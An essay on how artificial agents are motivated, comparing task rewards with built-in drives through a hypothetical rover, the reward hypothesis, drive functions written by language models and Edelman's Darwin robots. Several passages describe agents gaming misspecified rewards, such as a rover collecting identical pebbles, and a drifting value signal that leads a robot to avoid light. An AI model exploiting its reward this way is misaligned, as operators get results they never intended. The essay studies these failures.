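Even an agent that values every outcome correctly must pursue a goal long enough to reach it. O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), argues that models built around maximising reward neglect this. People seem to value things differently when choosing a goal than when pursuing it. They choose cautiously because commitment narrows their attention and makes giving up unpleasant. O'Reilly uses this difference to explain why people put off tasks such as doing their taxes, then find them less bad than expected.

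In O'Reilly's account, a goal combines a desired outcome, a plan and an estimate of whether the outcome is worth the effort. In one simulation, a rat called Emery lacks two things at a time, such as water and vitamins, in a maze with four kinds of food and drink. Its needs, the possible outcomes and the available plans influence one another until the network settles on a target. Emery then keeps that target, and progress towards it produces bursts of simulated dopamine.

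Clarion's bonus for the current goal and Psi's selection threshold also keep an agent from switching goals too easily. O'Reilly's proposal goes further because commitment changes what the agent counts as progress or failure. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, an online account of the current theory, describes an agent that compares its progress with the costs and benefits it expected when it chose the goal. If the goal takes too long, the agent either tries harder or gives up, and giving up produces a learning signal that corresponds to disappointment.

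Commitment matters most in long sequences of actions. If a rover has a 5 per cent chance of choosing a wrong action at each step, it has only a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. Some mistakes are easy to correct, but in difficult terrain a single one may ruin the plan. An active goal reduces this risk by making the rover more likely to choose actions that fit the plan.

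Procrastination is weaker evidence for a separate way of valuing goals. A person who strongly prefers immediate rewards would also put off their taxes, and someone who overestimated the work would also be pleasantly surprised by how little effort they took. A better test would compare how people value the same outcome just before and just after they commit to it, without giving them any new information.

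O'Reilly's theory also keeps reward. In Rubicon, reaching a goal produces a positive reward signal, which the agent uses to update its expectations. If each goal lasted for only one action, the system would look much like ordinary reinforcement learning. The theory therefore favours goals that last from seconds to minutes, long enough to produce a result the agent can check but short enough to limit the harm from a bad choice.

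## What is gained and lost compared with writing a reward for each task?

Engineers who train an agent by reward can write a new reward for each task, or they can build in standing drives and add each task as one more motive. Suppose the rover has to map a crater, then collect rock samples, and finally park on a ridge to relay radio signals for a second rover.

### Three jobs for one rover

With task rewards, engineers might start by giving a rover one point for every square metre it maps. In training, the rover learns to steer round boulders and to refuel. But flat plain earns as much per square metre as crater rim, so the rover maps only the plain. The engineers then add a bonus for the rim and retrain the rover.

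For the second job, the engineers set the reward at one point per rock. The rover can still drive, but its value function estimates how much mapping each place leads to, so it has to learn how many more rocks a trip to the fuel depot lets it collect. It then fills its hold with identical pebbles from beside the lander, and the engineers rewrite the reward again. The third reward is one point per hour of radio contact, and the rover has to relearn when to leave for fuel. It receives no reward between jobs, so it has no reason to fill its tank for the next one.

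With standing drives, the engineers choose the needs, set-points and weights once. The rover's knowledge of depots stays useful from job to job, because the value of fuel depends on how full the tank is, not on the job. Between jobs the rover refuels and explores, and it may find a route that it later uses to collect samples. But while it is parked on the ridge relaying signals for the second rover, it discovers nothing, so its drive to explore grows until it leaves for a nearby canyon and cuts off the second rover. The engineers can give the relay order more weight, but if they give it too much, the rover will stay on the ridge until its tank is empty.

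| | A reward for each job | Standing drives plus orders |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' work | Write, test and repair a reward before every job | Choose needs and weights once, then weigh each order against them |
| What carries over | Skills such as driving | Skills, current deficits and learned ways to meet needs |
| Between jobs | No reason to act | Refuels and explores |
| Typical failure | Earns points in a way nobody intended | Leaves the job to serve a need, or neglects a need to do the job |

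The difference is smaller in practice. Engineers could add the same penalty for low fuel to all three rewards, and if they kept it there permanently, it would be very close to a fuel drive. They could also train a single policy that takes the current job as an input, so that more of its learning carries over from one job to another.

For some robots, though, nobody can write the task reward in advance. Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots* that a designer has to know both the task and the surroundings to write one. If designers can't foresee where a robot will work, they can only define what it should achieve in terms of its internal variables. The robot then has to discover which states of a new place reduce its drives. For instance, it might learn that plugging itself into a wall socket reduces its drive for energy.

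### What a single reward can express

The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If it is true, drives can't give an agent any goal that a reward could not.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis but work out the conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a whole sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

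- *Completeness*: for any two options, the operators prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in their ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
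- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step to the start of two histories can shrink the difference in value between them but can't reverse it.

The value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with history h is then:

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount factor γ can vary from step to step. The first four axioms are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty, and they are enough to guarantee that every history has a value. An engineer could define each step's reward as the resulting change in that value, but without the fifth axiom, the agent might need to remember its entire past to compute that reward.

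Some ordinary instructions violate the fifth axiom, such as telling the rover to come back by a different route from the one it took out. Returning by the south is good after a northern trip and bad after a southern one, so changing the outward route reverses the preference. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that no reward based only on the current state and action can express certain tasks, including ones with this structure. Adding a record of the outward route to the state solves the problem. A fuel gauge similarly records the history that matters to the fuel drive. The value of two more litres depends on how much fuel the rover has burned and taken on since it landed, and the gauge summarises that in one number.

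A limit on an average violates independence. Suppose the operators want as many samples as possible, provided the rover uses no more than 50 litres per trip on average.

| Trip | Samples | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 12 | 60 litres |
| Medium | 8 | 45 litres |
| Short | 2 | 20 litres |

The operators prefer the medium trip to the long one because the long one breaks the limit. If there is a 50 per cent chance that bad weather will force the rover to make the short trip instead, planning the long trip gives an average of 7 samples and 40 litres, and planning the medium trip gives 5 samples and 32.5 litres. Both averages are within the limit, so the operators now prefer the long trip. No single reward can reproduce this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with constraints can fall outside the hypothesis.

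That counts against the hypothesis only if such a limit is a reasonable goal. Someone who considers independence part of rationality would tell the operators to replace the limit with a penalty for each litre of fuel used, but an operator with a fixed fuel budget might reasonably refuse.

Even where all five axioms hold, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for constructing it, but the algorithm needs the preferences as input, and operators who never thought about identical pebbles have no stated preference about them. The theorem is therefore little help with the mistakes the rover's engineers made. It also gives no reason to prefer task rewards over drives, since a reward computed from needs is a single number too.

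### Is maximising reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, knowledge and learning, can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A rover that earned points only for mapping would have to learn to judge slopes, remember depots and plan its fuel. On this view, a separate fuel drive might speed up learning, but a good enough learner wouldn't need it.

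Reinforcement learning's record gives this view some support. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* cites Sutton's 2019 argument that the biggest advances in AI have come from systems that learn with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge. The article credits reinforcement learning with the Go program AlphaGo and the newer reasoning language models. No drive-based architecture, including Clarion and Psi, has a comparable record. But Sutton's argument is mostly about how an agent should work out what to do. Even a system with very little built-in knowledge needs a reward from somewhere, and the pebble example shows that a capable learner can worsen the effects of a badly chosen one.

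Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), said the claim that reward is enough is so vague that it is almost meaningless. He objected that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence for the claim and keep asserting that known solutions are consistent with it. The objection has some force because rewards can be assigned to behaviour after the fact, just as an observer could assign utilities to Sloman's stone-rolling rover.

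Other critics accept reward but want more than one number. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and colleagues, contrasts a single reward with a vector with a separate entry for each objective. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) applies the objection to the safety of advanced AI. If the rover's reward were samples minus a penalty for endangering an astronaut, enough samples could outweigh any danger. Separate numbers would let the engineers set a limit on danger that holds however many samples the rover collects. Bowling and colleagues agree that a vector of rewards can express more goals than a single reward, but the additional goals violate at least one of their axioms. Agents with several drives also keep the numbers separate, at least until they choose a goal.

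Silver and Sutton have since moved closer to the drive designs in one respect. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. They want the rewards to be *grounded*, meaning they come from measured effects in the world and not from a person's opinion of how good an action looks. For the rover, grounded signals could include litres burned and hours of radio contact. A blog essay, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, describes how a high-level objective that represents human goals would select and combine such signals into a reward. It objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which signals to select or which should take priority when they conflict. Designers of drives face the same two decisions when they choose the needs and set the weights.

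### Learning things nobody wants

The main drawback of drives is that an agent that follows its own motives may learn nothing its users want. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem, and a way to measure it, for robots that explore without an assigned task and set their own goals. A robot first explores an environment freely, and then users give it tasks drawn at random from all those they might want done there. Its average performance on these tasks shows how useful its exploration was.

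In a laboratory with three objects on a table, a robot's free play will probably cover most of the tasks because there is so little to learn. In a home or a factory, the robot could spend its time on an almost unlimited number of surprising but useless effects. It could also search someone's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room because doing so is interesting. An idle rover might likewise study dust ripples when its operators want it to study rocks.

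A robot that learns only from a task reward has a narrower version of this problem. It may find the wrong way to earn the reward, but the reward has some connection to the task.

### Purposes, desires and goals

Baldassarre and colleagues try to direct exploration without giving up its benefits. They separate three things that a task reward combines. A *purpose* is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as sorting fruit into different containers. A *desire* is the robot's internal representation of that purpose, independent of any particular place. A *goal* is a specific state that satisfies the desire in one place, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case. In another kitchen, the same desire might lead to apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

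Baldassarre and colleagues use *needs* for desires that designers build in, such as keeping the battery charged, and *missions* for desires that the robot acquires from its users. Both guide what the robot explores, so a robot with the fruit mission would practise with fruit and containers before investigating the curtains. A later version of the framework renames desires "robot purposes", but the older word makes it easier to distinguish what the robot represents from what people want.

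The framework leaves designers with three main problems.

#### Aligning desires with purposes

A robot's desire matches a purpose if the same states satisfy both in every place the robot might work. Designers can build the desire in, but they may describe the purpose badly. Users can state the purpose in words, which are often ambiguous, or the robot can infer it from examples, which takes a lot of feedback and may not generalise.

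How much the rover has to learn also depends on the purpose. If the operators want one basalt sample, it only needs to reach one satisfactory state reliably. If they want it to be ready to fetch any rock they name next month, it has to learn to reach as many of the possible states as it can. Baldassarre and colleagues give a separate formula for each case, and a reward for a single delivery would suit only the first.

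#### Grounding purposes in goals

A robot with the right desire still has to work out what would satisfy that desire in a new place. To sort fruit, it has to recognise the fruit and the containers, generate possible arrangements and pick one that fits. It then has to learn how to produce that arrangement, which Baldassarre and colleagues later list as a separate problem. An engineer who writes a task reward usually works out the goal by hand, specifying which objects and positions earn points.

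#### Arbitrating between desires

When a robot can serve several desires together, Baldassarre and colleagues add them up:

total utility = Σ priority × utility

The utility measures how well a state satisfies one desire, and the priority measures how much that desire matters compared with the others. The recommended approach is to change only the priorities when circumstances change, because changing the utilities would also distort which states the robot prefers for a given desire. A stricter alternative is a fixed ranking, in which safety always comes before the users' missions.

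They illustrate the sum with an imaginary household robot. It has a built-in need for energy with a priority of 2, and its user gives it a mission to visit a person during the day with a priority of 10. The robot therefore charges only when the utility of charging is more than five times that of a visit, so it risks draining its battery. At night it sometimes passes close to the sleeping person. The user lowers the mission's priority to 5, which reduces the threshold to two and a half times, and adds a negative utility for night visits. The robot now recharges when it has to and leaves the sleeping person alone. The user could correct the robot's behavior by changing a few numbers, without changing its need for energy, but only after seeing it misbehave.

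Romero and colleagues had already run into the same problem with a real robot, a two-armed Baxter at a table. Its task drive fell to zero when the robot had assembled a piece and put it in a storage area. A second drive fell when a person gave the robot a thumbs-up. A third led it to keep the room bright enough for its cameras.

The same drives led to different goals as the situation changed. One operator gave a thumbs-up after inspecting every assembled piece, and another after the robot had filled a basket. The robot recognised their faces and did what each one wanted. When the experimenters removed the button that turned on the lamp, the drive for light led the robot to ask a person for help. A reward for pressing the button would then have been useless. However, the robot started this part of the experiment with six skills and most of the links between drives and goals already in memory,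 so that part mainly tested how it chose between things it knew.

The robot's behaviour depended heavily on the weights. Romero and colleagues tried seven combinations in four situations, for 400 time steps each. When the task drive outweighed the drive to satisfy people, the robot ignored the operators. When the task drive outweighed the drive for light, the room went dark and the robot stopped after two pieces. Only three of the seven combinations produced the behaviour the designers wanted. In *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro propose that the robot should balance its drives itself. The designers would then not have to search for the right weights, but the robot would decide how much weight to give to satisfying people.

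### Turning a request into drives

Language models offer a new way to get from a user's purpose to the robot's desires. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, built a system that uses three of them in sequence:

1. The first model rewrites the user's request as a precise description and asks questions until the user confirms it.
2. The second divides the description into missions, each with a weight.
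3. The third writes a drive function for each mission, which should be zero only when the robot has accomplished the mission and should grow as the robot gets further from it.

The user can also show the system a picture of the result, which a fourth model describes in words. The robot's built-in motives include an *alignment need*, which makes it ask for clarification until it has a clear account of what the user wants.

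Given a request to put a red apple on the right side of the table and a green one on the left, the models produced four missions. In these missions, x is the position from left to right, and the gripper value is 1 when the gripper holds something and 0 when it is empty.

| Mission | Weight | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | (1 − gripper) + distance from hand to red apple |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | max(0, 0.5 − x of red apple) |
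| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | (1 − gripper) + distance from hand to green apple |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | max(0, x of green apple − 0.5) |

If the red apple is at 0.3, its second drive is 0.2, and this drive falls to zero once the apple passes the middle of the table.

The weights rise from one mission to the next because the prompt called for an order, but they are also described in the system as measures of importance, and these two uses can conflict. If the robot's empty hand is 0.2 from each apple, the weighted drive is 0.24 for grasping the red apple and 0.72 for grasping the green one. A robot that always served the strongest drive would therefore start with the green apple, which is the later step. The wrong order does no harm with apples, but it would ruin a stack that needs the largest piece at the bottom. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' robot doesn't rely on this rule alone,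 because it learns a sequence of actions from rewards that the drives generate.

#### The 45 requests

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues chose three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. They wrote 15 vague requests for each, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They ran all 45 requests with and without a picture, and with and without a dialogue with the user.

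To check the first model, they scored how close its descriptions were in meaning to ideal ones they had written, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without dialogue, adding a picture significantly improved the descriptions for the apples and the baskets but not for the stack. With dialogue, scores were high for all three purposes, with or without a picture. The picture mainly saved time, reducing the average dialogue from 4.5 rounds to 3. Some dialogues without a picture took as many as 11 rounds.

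An expert then judged whether the missions and drives were valid. All the missions generated from the ideal descriptions were valid. Those generated from the models' own descriptions were valid much more often when the user had taken part in a dialogue, so the researchers tested drive functions only for those cases. The drives for sorting cylinders into baskets were very good, and those for the apples were nearly as good as the ones from the ideal descriptions. The system failed in 6 of the 15 stacking cases.

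The stacking failures also show that a high similarity score does not guarantee an unambiguous description. The descriptions had scored well after the dialogue, but Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute the failures to ambiguities that remained in them. Two descriptions can use nearly the same words and still differ on which cylinder goes at the bottom.

#### The robot

The researchers gave the complete system one further purpose and tested it in simulation and on a physical robot. The robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently reached the goal in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. It wandered far less than a robot that explored only for novelty.

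Comparing the generated drives with novelty seeking is a weak test, because a robot that seeks novelty has no information about the cylinder or the box. The result shows that the generated drives can direct a robot, but not that they work better than a task reward. A more direct test could have the same language model write an ordinary reward from the same description, train a second robot on it, and then give both robots a new request or move them to a different table.

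#### Is a drive written from a request still a drive?

The apple drives affect behaviour before any task training, but they fail the other two tests for a built-in drive. They don't persist when the task changes, because the next request replaces them. They also depend on the positions of the apples, which reflect progress on the task rather than the robot's own condition. In effect, the language model has written a task reward in the form of a drive.

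These formulas don't fit Baldassarre and colleagues' idea of a desire very well either. A desire to sort fruit should work in any kitchen, but the formulas mention a red apple and the middle of one table. The third model has done the grounding along with the translation, so a robot in a new kitchen would need new formulas. The formulas also wouldn't work as standing motives. When the robot has sorted both apples and opened its gripper, each of the two grasping drives is at least 1, so a robot that kept acting on them would pick an apple up again.

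The alignment need is a better candidate. It persists across requests, depends on whether the robot has a confirmed account of what the user wants, and leads the robot to ask questions before it has learned anything about the job. However, the user decides when the robot has understood, so a user who agrees too soon satisfies the need while the description is still ambiguous. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues found that repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when a description was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. As a possible check, they suggest that the robot could treat such differences as a reason to ask the user again.

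## What have robots with built-in value systems learned?

Users have to define success for a robot that takes its desires from them, but young animals learn to look, reach and walk without anyone telling them what counts as success. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed that evolution gives animals a few coarse values and that they learn skills from experience. To test the idea, Edelman's group built a series of simulated brains called Darwin, several of which controlled real robots.

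### Coarse values and learned skills

*Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993) treats learning as a kind of selection. A growing brain produces many slightly different circuits, and experience then strengthens the ones that work. Selection needs a criterion, and in Edelman's theory animals inherit it in the form of values, such as "seeing is better than not seeing". The simulation Darwin III implemented this value as a rule that strengthened recently active connections when the centre of the retina was strongly stimulated, without specifying how to move the eye.

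Darwin III had one movable eye and an arm with four joints, in a simulated world of randomly moving objects. The arm flailed at first, but with experience the eye began to follow objects and the arm began to reach for them. A separate value, which favoured having the hand close to an object, trained the reaching. No two copies of Darwin III behaved identically, because the starting activity of the network and the movement of the objects depended on random numbers. Darwin IV controlled a wheeled robot a metre high, which learned to track a moving light and to collect and sort blocks.

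Removing the value circuits stopped all learning. Without them, Darwin III's behaviour did not converge on anything, and Darwin IV did not sort its blocks.

### How a value signal changes connections

In *The idea of value*, a 2005 Web of Stories interview, Edelman counts about six value systems in the brain. One of them, the locus coeruleus, consists of small clusters of cells that release noradrenaline all over the brain, as if "through a leaky hose". The robots' value systems imitate this arrangement with a small group of units that fires when something important happens, sending a signal to large parts of the network at once.

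The same signal reaches every connection in those areas, but it changes only the ones in use. In its simplest form, the *three-factor rule* is:

change in connection = η × sender's activity × receiver's activity × V

Here η is the learning rate and V is the value signal. Suppose a robot is looking at a striped block when it "tastes" the block and finds it good, which makes the robot approach. With η at 0.1 and made-up activities between 0 and 1, the rule gives these changes:

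| Connection and moment | Sender | Receiver | V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes to approach, during the taste | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.072 |
| Stripes to retreat, during the taste | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blobs to approach, during the taste | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes to approach, with nothing to taste | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Without V, the rule would strengthen a connection whenever its two units were active together, whether or not the pairing was useful. The value signal limits learning to times when something good happens, but it doesn't indicate the cause. If a shadow fell across the wall during the taste, the link from shadows to approach would also grow. With repetition, the link from stripes gradually becomes stronger than the link from shadows, because only the stripes are present every time.

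*Supporting Online Material for Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) gives a fuller version of the learning rule for a later robot, Darwin VII. A connection strengthens only if the receiver's activity is above a threshold, and weakens if it is below. Each connection also drifts slowly back towards its original strength. The text includes the sender's activity as a factor, but the printed equation leaves it out. The value signal builds up for about a second after the robot tastes something and fades within two seconds, so learning continues briefly after the taste.

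In the robot Darwin VII, the value signal is positive after both good and bad tastes. It marks the event as important, while the taste itself triggers a built-in reflex to approach if it is good or retreat if it is bad. The learning rule therefore links what the robot sees to whichever reflex the taste triggered.

### Learning from the taste of blocks

Darwin VII had a camera, two microphones and a gripper that "tasted" blocks by measuring how well they conducted electricity. Its simulated brain had about 20,000 units and 450,000 connections. Edelman's *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* describes an enclosure containing metal blocks with two kinds of pattern. Striped blocks conducted well, which the designers had arbitrarily defined as a good taste. Blocks with blobs conducted poorly and tasted bad. The two kinds also emitted tones of different pitch.

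At first, only taste was strong enough to trigger the approach and retreat responses, so the robot picked up both kinds of block equally often. After about ten encounters with each kind, it responded to the pattern alone. It kept gripping striped blocks and backed away from those with blobs, and more than 90 per cent of its responses were correct. Edelman's group repeated the training with seven "subjects", which shared one robot body but started with different random connections and had different experiences.

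Twenty tastes is very little training, but the designers had made the problem easy. The first visual areas already contained units that responded to blobs, to short horizontal lines and to short vertical lines. Approach and retreat were built in too, so the robot had to learn only which pattern should trigger which response. It learned this from its own encounters, because the pairing of patterns with tastes was not fixed in its brain. Edelman also reports reversal learning, in which the experimenters switched the tastes after the first round of training.

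Darwin VII has a value system but no drive for good-tasting blocks. The hundredth striped block tastes as good as the first, because the taste doesn't reduce any deficit in the robot. In Psi, by contrast, refuelling produces pleasure only when the agent is short of fuel.

### When the value system itself learns

A value signal that fires only when a robot tastes a block comes too late to guide the steps that lead the robot there. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) addressed this by letting the connections into the value system change too. A cue that regularly comes before a valuable event can then activate the value system on its own. They call the built-in kind of value *innate value* and the learned kind *acquired value*.

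Their simulated brain learned to turn its eye towards a visual stimulus, and it improved when the value system could acquire new triggers. Wu, in *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, reports that the intact model in this test learned markedly more efficiently than one with a connection into the value system cut. In another simulation, the model learned to distinguish between sounds with no direct reward, and even with slight punishment. The sounds gained their value from other cues that had already acquired it.

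Friston and colleagues compare this process with reinforcement learning, in which value also spreads back to earlier states. This process differs mainly in using one diffuse signal both to store what the agent has learned to value and to control further learning.

Darwin V tested acquired value in a mobile robot, using the same kinds of striped and blobbed objects as Darwin VII. In *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior*, Sporns and colleagues (2001) report that only taste activated the value system at first. As the robot learned to tell the objects apart by sight, seeing them began to activate the value system too. When a sound reliably came before a bad object appeared, the robot learned to reject the object on hearing the sound.

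With acquired value switched off, the value signal did not transfer to earlier cues, and the robot's learned avoidance quickly disappeared. A likely reason is that a robot that successfully avoids bad objects stops tasting them, so its value system no longer fires to renew the avoidance. Learning about good objects doesn't fade this way, because the robot keeps picking them up. With acquired value on, the sight of a bad object is enough to renew the avoidance. However, if the object later became harmless, a robot that always retreated on sight would never learn that it had changed.

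Darwin X used learned predictions of value to navigate. In a 16-by-14-foot enclosure, it had to find a circle of black paper that its camera could not distinguish from the floor. An infrared sensor detected the circle at close range and triggered a positive value signal, while hitting a wall triggered a negative one. How much the robot learned each time depended on the difference between successive predictions of value, much like the prediction error δ. Edelman reports that, across nine subjects with 16 trials each, the median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 seconds in the last four. When the experimenters removed the circle, trained robots searched mostly where it had been.

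Comparing early and late trials shows that Darwin X learned, but not that it learned better than an ordinary reinforcement-learning robot would have. Its value for the hidden circle is also hard to tell apart from a task reward. To learn a new task, such as finding the door, the robot would need a new sensor or a new connection to the value system.

### How specific should a value be?

Pfeifer and Scheier support value systems for robots, but in their 1999 book *Understanding Intelligence* they acknowledge a trade-off. A very specific value system leaves an agent little flexibility, while a very general one doesn't constrain the agent's behavior enough. Rohde and Di Paolo quote the passage in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*.

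Suppose the rover's value system fires whenever its gripper closes on a piece of basalt. The rover should soon become good at picking up basalt, but the signal doesn't help it learn to dig or clean its camera. If the value system instead fires whenever the rover refuels after running low, the signal is useful on any terrain and during any task. But the rover may make thousands of movements between refills, and a signal that fades within two seconds can strengthen only the last few.

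Rutkowska (1996), in *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development*, describes a robot with fairly specific values. Scheier and Pfeifer built it to learn which objects it could grasp, which it could push and which it should ignore. Grasping and pushing each had its own value. The robot could physically slap or shake an object, as infants do, and might have done so by accident, but neither action could become part of its behaviour because no value would reinforce it.

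Acquired value eases the trade-off, because a robot can start with a general value and learn specific cues for it. Rohde and Di Paolo note that Sporns and Edelman also allowed for several interacting value systems, or for hierarchies from general to specific. But a cue can acquire value only by coming before something that already has it. Darwin V could learn to value a pattern or a sound that predicted good taste, but it had no way to learn to value a tidy floor. Novelty and competence are another kind of value, one that a robot can satisfy almost anywhere.

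### A ghost in the machine?

Edelman wanted to explain how organised behaviour could arise without a program that specifies it. Rutkowska asks whether value schemes bring such a program back as a "vestigial" ghost in the machine. The ghost is the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's image of a mind that runs the body from inside.

Her main example is the value that trained Darwin III to reach. That value, "hand close to object", is an observer's description of the task that the designers wrote into the machine. Like a conventional goal, it specifies when the movement has succeeded, although it doesn't plan the movement. Attributing the value to evolution leaves unexplained how evolution produced it. There also can't be a separate value for every behaviour that infants acquire.

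Rutkowska also doubts that Darwin III acquired a new skill rather than tuning an existing one, and compares its training records with Hess's 1956 experiment on chicks. Newly hatched chicks peck inaccurately, but within a couple of weeks their pecks cluster on the grain. Chicks wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways also became more consistent, but their pecks clustered to one side of the grain, so practice had made an inborn movement more precise without correcting its aim.

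The chicks are an imperfect comparison. A robot whose value system fired only when it touched the grain would get no signal if it consistently missed, so it should eventually correct for the prisms. Putting prisms in front of such a robot's camera would be a simple test of whether its value system does more than tune.

Edelman argues that the loss of all organised behaviour after the value circuits were removed shows that learning by selection needs values. Rutkowska thinks it suggests that the built-in value produces some of the behaviour that the theory credits to individual experience. Both readings predict this result, so it can't settle the question. Rutkowska's objection is strongest against a theory of infant development, because a value as specific as "hand close to object" assumes much of what the theory should explain. It matters less to an engineer, who can openly choose the values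 that evolution would supply in an animal. But built-in values still restrict a robot's behaviour, as they did in Scheier and Pfeifer's robot.

### A value signal that lost its meaning

Rutkowska's objections concern where values come from and how much they specify. Rohde and Di Paolo instead tested whether a value signal still means the same thing after learning has changed the agent's behaviour.

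The first experiments evolved controllers for a simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors. Each sensor registered only whether the light was within its range, not how bright or how far away it was. Controllers evolved in populations of 30 and were selected for driving to a light and for producing a signal that tracked how close the robot was to it. The signal had no effect on the robot's behaviour in these experiments.

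One evolved controller was simple enough to analyse completely. Its signal depended on just the two sensors.

| Sensors that detect the light | Signal | What the robot is usually doing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, or only the right | About 0 | Turning right to find the light |
| Both | About 0.5 | Approaching the light |
| Only the left | About 0.8 | Circling the light |

"Light on the left is good" works because of the way this robot drives, but it makes no sense as a general standard. The robot turns right until its left sensor detects the light, approaches with the light slightly to its left, and then circles anticlockwise, which keeps the light on its left. Averaged over short periods, the signal closely followed the robot's progress, although neither sensor could measure distance.

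Rohde and Di Paolo then used this signal as a value system. They kept the part of the network that produced it fixed and let evolution adjust only the three connections from the sensors to the motors. This time evolution selected for a high signal rather than for reaching the light. Light-seeking deteriorated quickly, even though the connections changed only slightly, and after 50 generations the robot avoided the light.

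The signal was still computed from the sensors in the same way, but the robot could now raise it by keeping the light on its left and out of range of its right sensor, whether or not it got closer to the light. Rohde and Di Paolo call this change *semantic drift* because the signal gradually comes to reward different behaviour from the behaviour it used to indicate.

Another of their results helps explain why the decay was so fast. They evolved the signal in robots that were already good at finding lights, keeping the light-seeking behaviour fixed in some runs and letting it continue to evolve in others. On average, the robots with fixed behaviour were better at both finding lights and estimating their progress. The researchers had expected the opposite, because behaviour that was still evolving could adapt to make progress easier to estimate. Instead, small changes in behaviour disrupted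 the estimate, which is a serious weakness in a signal meant to guide such changes.

Rohde and Di Paolo also let the signal feed back into the network. In some of the resulting robots, light-seeking depended on the unit that produced the signal, but only because that unit passed an inverted copy of the right sensor's reading to the right motor. The unit's activity rose with the robot's success, so someone recording from it might conclude that it evaluated performance. Similarly, brain cells that fire at important events may belong to a value system, but the correlation alone does not establish that they do.

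### What a defender can answer

The experiment is strong evidence against value signals that indicate success only while the agent behaves in a particular way. The signals in the Darwin robots depended less on behaviour. A block conducts electricity equally well whichever side the robot approaches from, and the infrared sensor detects the hidden circle whatever route Darwin X takes. A reward based on a fuel gauge likewise would not drift just because the rover started driving differently.

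Rohde and Di Paolo accept that a value system can work if designers separate it completely from the rest of the agent and fix its meaning in advance, and that robotics experiments can be controlled tightly enough to do this. But they object that such a system can't generate new values or adapt when the body changes. For example, if the contacts in Darwin VII's gripper corroded, every block would seem to conduct poorly and would therefore taste bad. The robot would learn to avoid all the blocks, because no other part of it could detect the mistake.

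Acquired values are more vulnerable than innate ones because they depend on a regularity that may end. If striped blocks started to taste bad, Darwin V would discover this the next time it gripped one, and the innate value of taste could correct the acquired value of stripes. If blocks it had learned to avoid started to taste good, it would discover this only if it sometimes tasted them anyway. Rohde and Di Paolo's robot had nothing similar to correct its evolved signal.

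A defender could also object to how Rohde and Di Paolo adjusted the connections. They used evolution as a stand-in for learning during a robot's lifetime, and evolution kept whichever variants produced the highest signal. The three-factor rule changes only connections that are active around an important event, and Darwin VII's version also pulls them back towards their original strengths. Such a rule might have slowed or stopped the decay. Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge another limitation, which is that their task did not require the robot to adapt over a long period.

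Two experiments with the same simulated robot could distinguish between these explanations. One would keep the evolved signal but adjust the connections by the three-factor rule. The other would keep evolution but replace the signal with a sensor that fires when the robot touches the lamp. If the robot still sought the light only in the second experiment, the signal would be at fault, not the method of adjustment.

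A more ambitious answer is to derive value from the agent's own survival. *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems* counts a process as functional if it contributes to the agent's self-maintenance. It proposes a general-purpose value system based on homeostatic plasticity, in which units change their connections to keep their own activity within a certain range. Such a system would not need a separate value for grasping or pushing, which would address Rutkowska's complaint about restricted behaviour. But it is at the general end of Pfeifer and Scheier's trade-off, so it may give a robot too little guidance to learn how to close its gripper on a block.

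## What does a built-in drive to learn add?

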